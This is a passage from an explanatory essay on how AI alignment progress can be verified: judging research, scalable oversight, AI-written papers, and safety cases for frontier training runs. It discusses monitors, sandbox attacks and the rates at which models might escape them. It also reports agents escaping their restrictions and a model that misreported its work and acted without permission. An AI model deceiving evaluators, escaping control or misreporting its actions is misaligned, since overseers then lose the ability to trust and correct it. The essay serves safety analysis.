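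The notes also mention a much smaller goal, which is for an AI system to do something with a strawberry that requires very advanced technology, with less than a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. A laboratory could easily check the first condition by inspecting the strawberry, but a single attempt would give little evidence about the risk. People would have a 60 percent chance of surviving if the true risk were 40 percent, and would still have a 40 percent chance if it were 60 percent, so survival would be only one and a half times as likely at the acceptable risk as at the unacceptable one. Repeating the attempt to get a better estimate would mean taking the same risk again.

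Carlsmith describes the other extreme, a picture he says he first formed from reading Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI. In this picture, people have solved alignment when they can build a system they would happily give almost unlimited power. Verifying this would require knowing what people would value after ideal reflection, and Carlsmith doubts that those values are well defined. He argues that a system that answers questions honestly would probably be enough, since people could ask it whether they would regret a plan if they understood it. ELK set out to build something close to this but lacks a definition of "knows", so this approach lacks one too.

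### Whether research is easier to judge than to do

Many researchers hope to hand much of the remaining alignment work to AI systems. They would need to tell good research from bad as the systems produced it, but they would not need a test for the whole problem now.

Jan Leike proposed training AI systems to do alignment research when he led alignment research at OpenAI. In a passage quoted in Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, he wrote that this approach "doesn't require humans to solve all alignment problems themselves". His argument depends on research being easier to evaluate than to produce. For example, a referee can read a paper in a day even if it took a year to produce. If people can rate research reliably, they can train an AI system to do more of the kind they rate highly.

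John Wentworth, who offered the bounty on natural latents, disagrees. He has argued that money can't buy expertise for a customer who can't recognize it. His example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774 although he could have paid for any treatment in Europe. An English farmer protected his family with cowpox that same year, but nobody at court could have distinguished that idea from the useless remedies on offer. A developer with a thousand AI-written plans for safe superintelligence may likewise be unable to tell which, if any, would work.

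The two arguments are partly about different kinds of research. A referee saves time by relying on what the field has already settled, such as which measurements are trustworthy and which assumptions are safe. One reader who replied to Ought's post thought that much alignment research is held back by background assumptions nobody realizes they should question. If the author and the referee share a bad assumption, the referee will not discover it by reading the paper.

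Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In *number-go-up* research, they ask whether a well-defined score improved. Much of the work on making AI systems more capable is of this kind.
- In *normal science*, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts, and whether the mathematics is correct. Much experimental alignment research belongs here.
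- In *conceptual research*, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, they have neither experiments nor proofs to rely on, and have to think about whether the argument is right.

People have a good record of reaching agreement in normal science and a much weaker one in conceptual research. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about Leike's plan when applied to experiments and formal work, and less so when applied to conceptual work. Separating these types of research seems a better way to frame the dispute than asking about research in general, and it explains why each side finds its own examples convincing.

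Yudkowsky objects that an AI system able to do world-saving research is already dangerous, whoever evaluates the results. In the same post, Ought quotes him as comparing a safely weak system that does such research to "nonwet water". Carlsmith replies in part that people must pass through this stage anyway. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research at the level of the best human experts, so building a safe AI researcher of that level can't be harder than building the superintelligence. This reply leaves open the possibility that both are out of reach.

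### Judging the output and judging the process

People can trust an answer because they have examined it or because they trust whatever produced it. Carlsmith calls these *output-focused* and *process-focused* evaluation. For example, a buyer uses output-focused evaluation when measuring how much electricity a solar cell generates, and process-focused evaluation when accepting the cell because the manufacturer's earlier cells worked or because the company would face ruinous lawsuits if it lied.

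Most checks rely partly on examining the answer and partly on trusting its source. The factors of a semiprime are among the few answers that people can check without considering where they came from. An ordinary set of tests for a solar cell works partly because the manufacturer is an ordinary company. If the manufacturer were instead a superintelligent system that wanted to deceive the buyer, it might design a cell that passes every test and still does not work as intended. Carlsmith thinks a good part of the alignment problem comes from this change. As AI systems do more work that people can't follow, people can check a smaller share of it themselves and have to rely more on the process that produced it or on an independent judge.

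The notes describe several ways to build trust in a process. One is to study how an AI system's ability carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't. Suppose physics problems come in three levels of difficulty, and people can check answers only at the first two. If they train the system on the first level and it also does well on the second, they have some reason to expect good answers on the third. This reasoning fails if the system can distinguish the levels people can check and behaves well only on those, so the developer also needs evidence that it isn't doing this. Planted-behavior tests supply some of that evidence, though it is uncertain how far their results apply to natural behavior.

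Another way is to examine the system's motives, for example by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. If a developer could confirm that the system was trying its hardest to do the task as asked, the developer could trust work that nobody can check directly. A third way is to list the main ways the output could be bad, such as deliberate manipulation or collusion with other systems, and rule them out one at a time. This method can miss problems that aren't on the list, a limit it shares with ARC's published counterexamples.

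Process-focused evaluation is the only option for an irreversible catastrophe, because nobody can wait to see whether the catastrophe happens and then reject the system that caused it. A claim that a system will be safe next year is a forecast, and people can judge a forecast in advance only by how it was made.

### What AI critics add

People can also use AI systems to help judge output, an approach known as *scalable oversight*. In the simplest version, an AI critic points to a flaw in a long piece of work, and a human judge checks that flaw instead of searching the whole text. Debate adds a second system that defends the work. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, counts debate among the most promising methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot judge efficiently.

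In 2022 Ought, a nonprofit that built AI tools for research, tried to turn steps such as criticism into concrete tasks. It offered $200 to $2,000 for each task that came with examples of good answers. In one of Ought's examples, the AI system proposes ideas for solving ELK and criticizes them. The specification keeps the results of ARC's contest out of the system's training data and reading so that it can't copy criticisms ARC had published. Ought required only some of the criticisms to be broadly correct and would accept others that were wrong or incoherent.

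The reader who worried about hidden assumptions also proposed an AI system that would look for them in past writing on alignment, and thought one real discovery would justify going through thousands of false alarms. That is a low standard for the system, and it leaves researchers with a lot of checking. If a researcher needs ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm, 5,000 of them take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The researcher must also recognize the real discovery among them.

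Critics help least when the judge doesn't understand the subject. Carlsmith finds it hard to see how any amount of AI help would let average workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, evaluate new research in string theory. They could understand a complaint about a missing minus sign, but would probably have to rely on what the two sides told them about whether it mattered. For questions beyond every human expert, there may be no better judge.

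A critic also adds little if it shares the faults of the system it criticizes. Carlsmith's notes compare this to a company that pays its own auditor. If a manufacturer funds and staffs the firm that approves its solar cell, the approval adds little to the manufacturer's own claim, whereas an outside auditor's approval would be evidence about the cell. Two AI models with the same developer and similar training data may be closer to the manufacturer and the firm it funds.

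### Experts who already knew the question

People who have spent months on a question ought to be the best judges of research on it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had such people grade work by AI agents. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, and additional computing credit. One of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agents' work as a conference submission.

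Both authors rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and both authors thought well of the literature reviews. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-made datasets, dropped the ideas within hours and wrote up negative results. These agents had no score to raise, unlike Anthropic's agents, which had done very well when they had one.

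The authors raised several kinds of objections, some much easier for an outsider to confirm than others. AI reviewers had already made many of the same points before the authors saw the papers.

| Author's objection | Corresponding point in the AI review | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A few signals failed, so the paper concludes that no such signal exists | Six hand-designed statistics don't establish this | Any careful reader |
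| The five main personality traits look hand-picked | The chosen traits are the friendliest possible case | A reader who knows how such experiments work |
| The paper repeats parts of earlier work | The result largely confirms what people already expected | Somebody who has read the earlier work |
| It is unclear why this way of describing traits matters | The paper makes no clear claim about controlling them | A specialist, and specialists might disagree |

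It hardly takes an expert to understand the first objection once somebody has pointed it out. The expert mainly contributed by knowing which objections were fatal. The AI reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important, answering deep criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Even when AI critics are honest, a judge can receive every true criticism and still reach the wrong verdict because nobody has weighed them.

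The AI agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The human authors' judgments call for the same caution, because they knew that AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. Without a good AI-written paper in the sample, nobody can tell how often such judges would reject one. Auditing studies deal with this problem by including innocent models, and a larger version of this study could include strong papers by people and hide who wrote each paper.

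Even so, the authors' verdict is probably more reliable than an ordinary conference's. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent, because if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they have 12 in common, each accepts 13 that the other rejects, so they disagree on 26. Committees that chose at random would have only about 6 papers in common, so referees do recognize quality to some extent, but a single acceptance is weak evidence of it.

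Acceptance by reviewers is an even weaker test when AI systems can produce papers easily. If a bad paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted, and need not mention any rejections. Careful experts would catch more of these papers, but reviewing a paper takes a specialist days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two.

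### A claim about one system

Developers have to decide whether to train and release particular models long before anyone agrees on what it means to solve alignment. To make these decisions, they can borrow the *safety case* from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI models. It holds that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk.

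A safety case is an argument for a claim about one system in one setting, not an attempt to show that alignment is solved. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For example, a developer might claim that a model will not reach the live internet during a training run. The developer could argue that the computers have no outside connection, that a monitor would detect any attempt to make one, and that the run would stop before the attempt succeeded. The evidence would include the network's configuration and the results of trial attacks. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then look for the weak step in the argument.

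In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The proposal followed a summer of incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

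Some of the guidelines are easy to inspect. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines in enough detail to show which parts an inspector could verify and which would still require judgment.

| Guideline | What an inspector could check | What would still need judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Keep agents' records in storage that nobody can alter | Whether an attempt to change a record fails | Whether the records include everything that matters |
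| Prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning | Which data the graders receive | Whether the written reasoning reflects what drives the model |
| Pause a run automatically after a serious alert | Whether a staged alert stops the run | Which actions should raise an alert |
| Monitor with high recall, so that few misaligned actions escape notice | What share of planted violations the monitor catches | Whether real violations resemble the planted ones |
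| Attack the sandbox (the closed environment where the model runs) using models from the current run | Whether any of the attacks succeeds | Whether the failures mean that the sandbox is secure |
| Track whether models recognize tests, and halt above set limits | Whether the measured rate exceeds the limit | Where to set the limit, and whether a model hides what it recognizes |

Attacking a sandbox can show that it is insecure but not that it is secure, because failed attacks only put an upper limit on the likely escape rate. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At that limit, a model that tried to escape 10,000 times during training would succeed about 100 times. The figure also assumes that later attempts are no cleverer than the test attacks, which may stop being true as training makes the model more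 capable.

The overall conclusion is harder to check than any single piece supporting it. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still help. As with ARC's three rare conditions, multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the chance that they all fail only if the failures are independent. They may not be, since an agent clever enough to get through the sandbox may also be good at deceiving the monitor. Someone has to judge how independent the layers are, usually from few past failures.

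Somebody also has to accept or reject a safety case. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public use. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These reviewers have access to evidence that outsiders lack, but none of them is a neutral third party. Like ARC in its contest, OpenAI both sets the standard and decides whether an answer meets it, though OpenAI has far more money at stake.

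OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but canceled the release after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Such findings are enough to stop a release, but a safety case would need more than good scores, because a model that did well on the same tests might be safer or might have recognized the tests. Mowshowitz was unsure whether OpenAI's proposal would be enough even if the company carried it out in full, but thought it would greatly improve on current practice.

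The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's November post extends the reviews to later stages. This narrow scope makes a safety case easier to check than Carlsmith's definition, but it also means that no number of safety cases is enough to meet that definition. Each one expires when the developer changes the model, its tools or its setting. An approved safety case for one company's model also does nothing to make a less careful company's models safer.

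### Work that nobody can score

A serious objection to seeking checkable problems is that if funders and developers insist on clear tests, researchers will move toward whatever they can measure, and the work they leave behind may matter most. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, a forum post about an earlier OpenAI plan, argues that the plan's metrics were unlikely to work for powerful systems with an incentive to deceive their developers. Progress on such metrics could continue until the systems became dangerous, and then stop being evidence of alignment.

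AI systems may strengthen this pull, since they improve fastest on work that a program can score. Research on making them more capable has far more such scores than conceptual work on alignment does. If AI speeds up capabilities research much more than this conceptual work, the gap between them will grow even if both move faster. Kirgis and colleagues add that most evaluations of AI research ability already use automatically scored tasks, which leave out choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognizing that an approach has failed. People who see only those results will tend to overestimate how much of research AI can do.

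Ought gives an example in which 70 percent of alignment research is easy enough to automate and 30 percent is not. If the whole program would take people ten years and AI does its share instantly, three years of human work remain. Further improvement on the easy part would not shorten that time, and the remaining work could take longer than three years if the measurable work draws researchers away from it.

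Carlsmith argues that measurable work can make the rest easier to evaluate. AI systems that do good experimental research could run huge numbers of tests on debate, on methods for reading a model's motives, and on how honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones. Researchers could then use the methods that pass to judge conceptual work. But if a developer automates the measurable work and moves straight on to more powerful systems, the help comes too late. Carlsmith considers a lack of time or investment among the most serious ways the plan could fail.

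In its agenda, the UK AI Security Institute tries to widen what researchers measure by calling for benchmarks that include "tasks without uniquely verifiable solutions, like research advice". A student who asks which of three experiments to run first may get several good answers and many bad ones, and no program can grade them against an answer key. The institute wants a benchmark to test whether reward models can distinguish good advice from bad.

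It adds the unusual requirement that progress on this benchmark should not simply follow general progress from more computing power and training on verifiable tasks. This guards against the problem that Ren and co-authors found in safety benchmarks. It also calls for problems on which larger models do no better than small ones, or do worse. Such problems are useful because a developer can't expect the next model to solve them without work on alignment.

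One of the institute's suggestions offers a partial way to check how well a judge evaluates uncheckable work. Researchers can build a task in which they see all of an agent's actions but the judge sees only some. This puts the judge in the position of a person supervising a more capable system, while the researchers can still score each verdict. As with planted goals, the researchers have created the judge's ignorance themselves, and a judge who copes with missing information may not cope with complete information that is too hard to understand.

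Research advice has no such hidden answer. The institute asks applicants to validate their benchmark empirically, and the most direct way would be to have researchers follow the advice and see how their projects turn out. That could take years, and a good suggestion can fail through bad luck. Asking experts to rate the advice is much faster, but the benchmark would then reward whatever those experts already believe, including shared assumptions they should have questioned.
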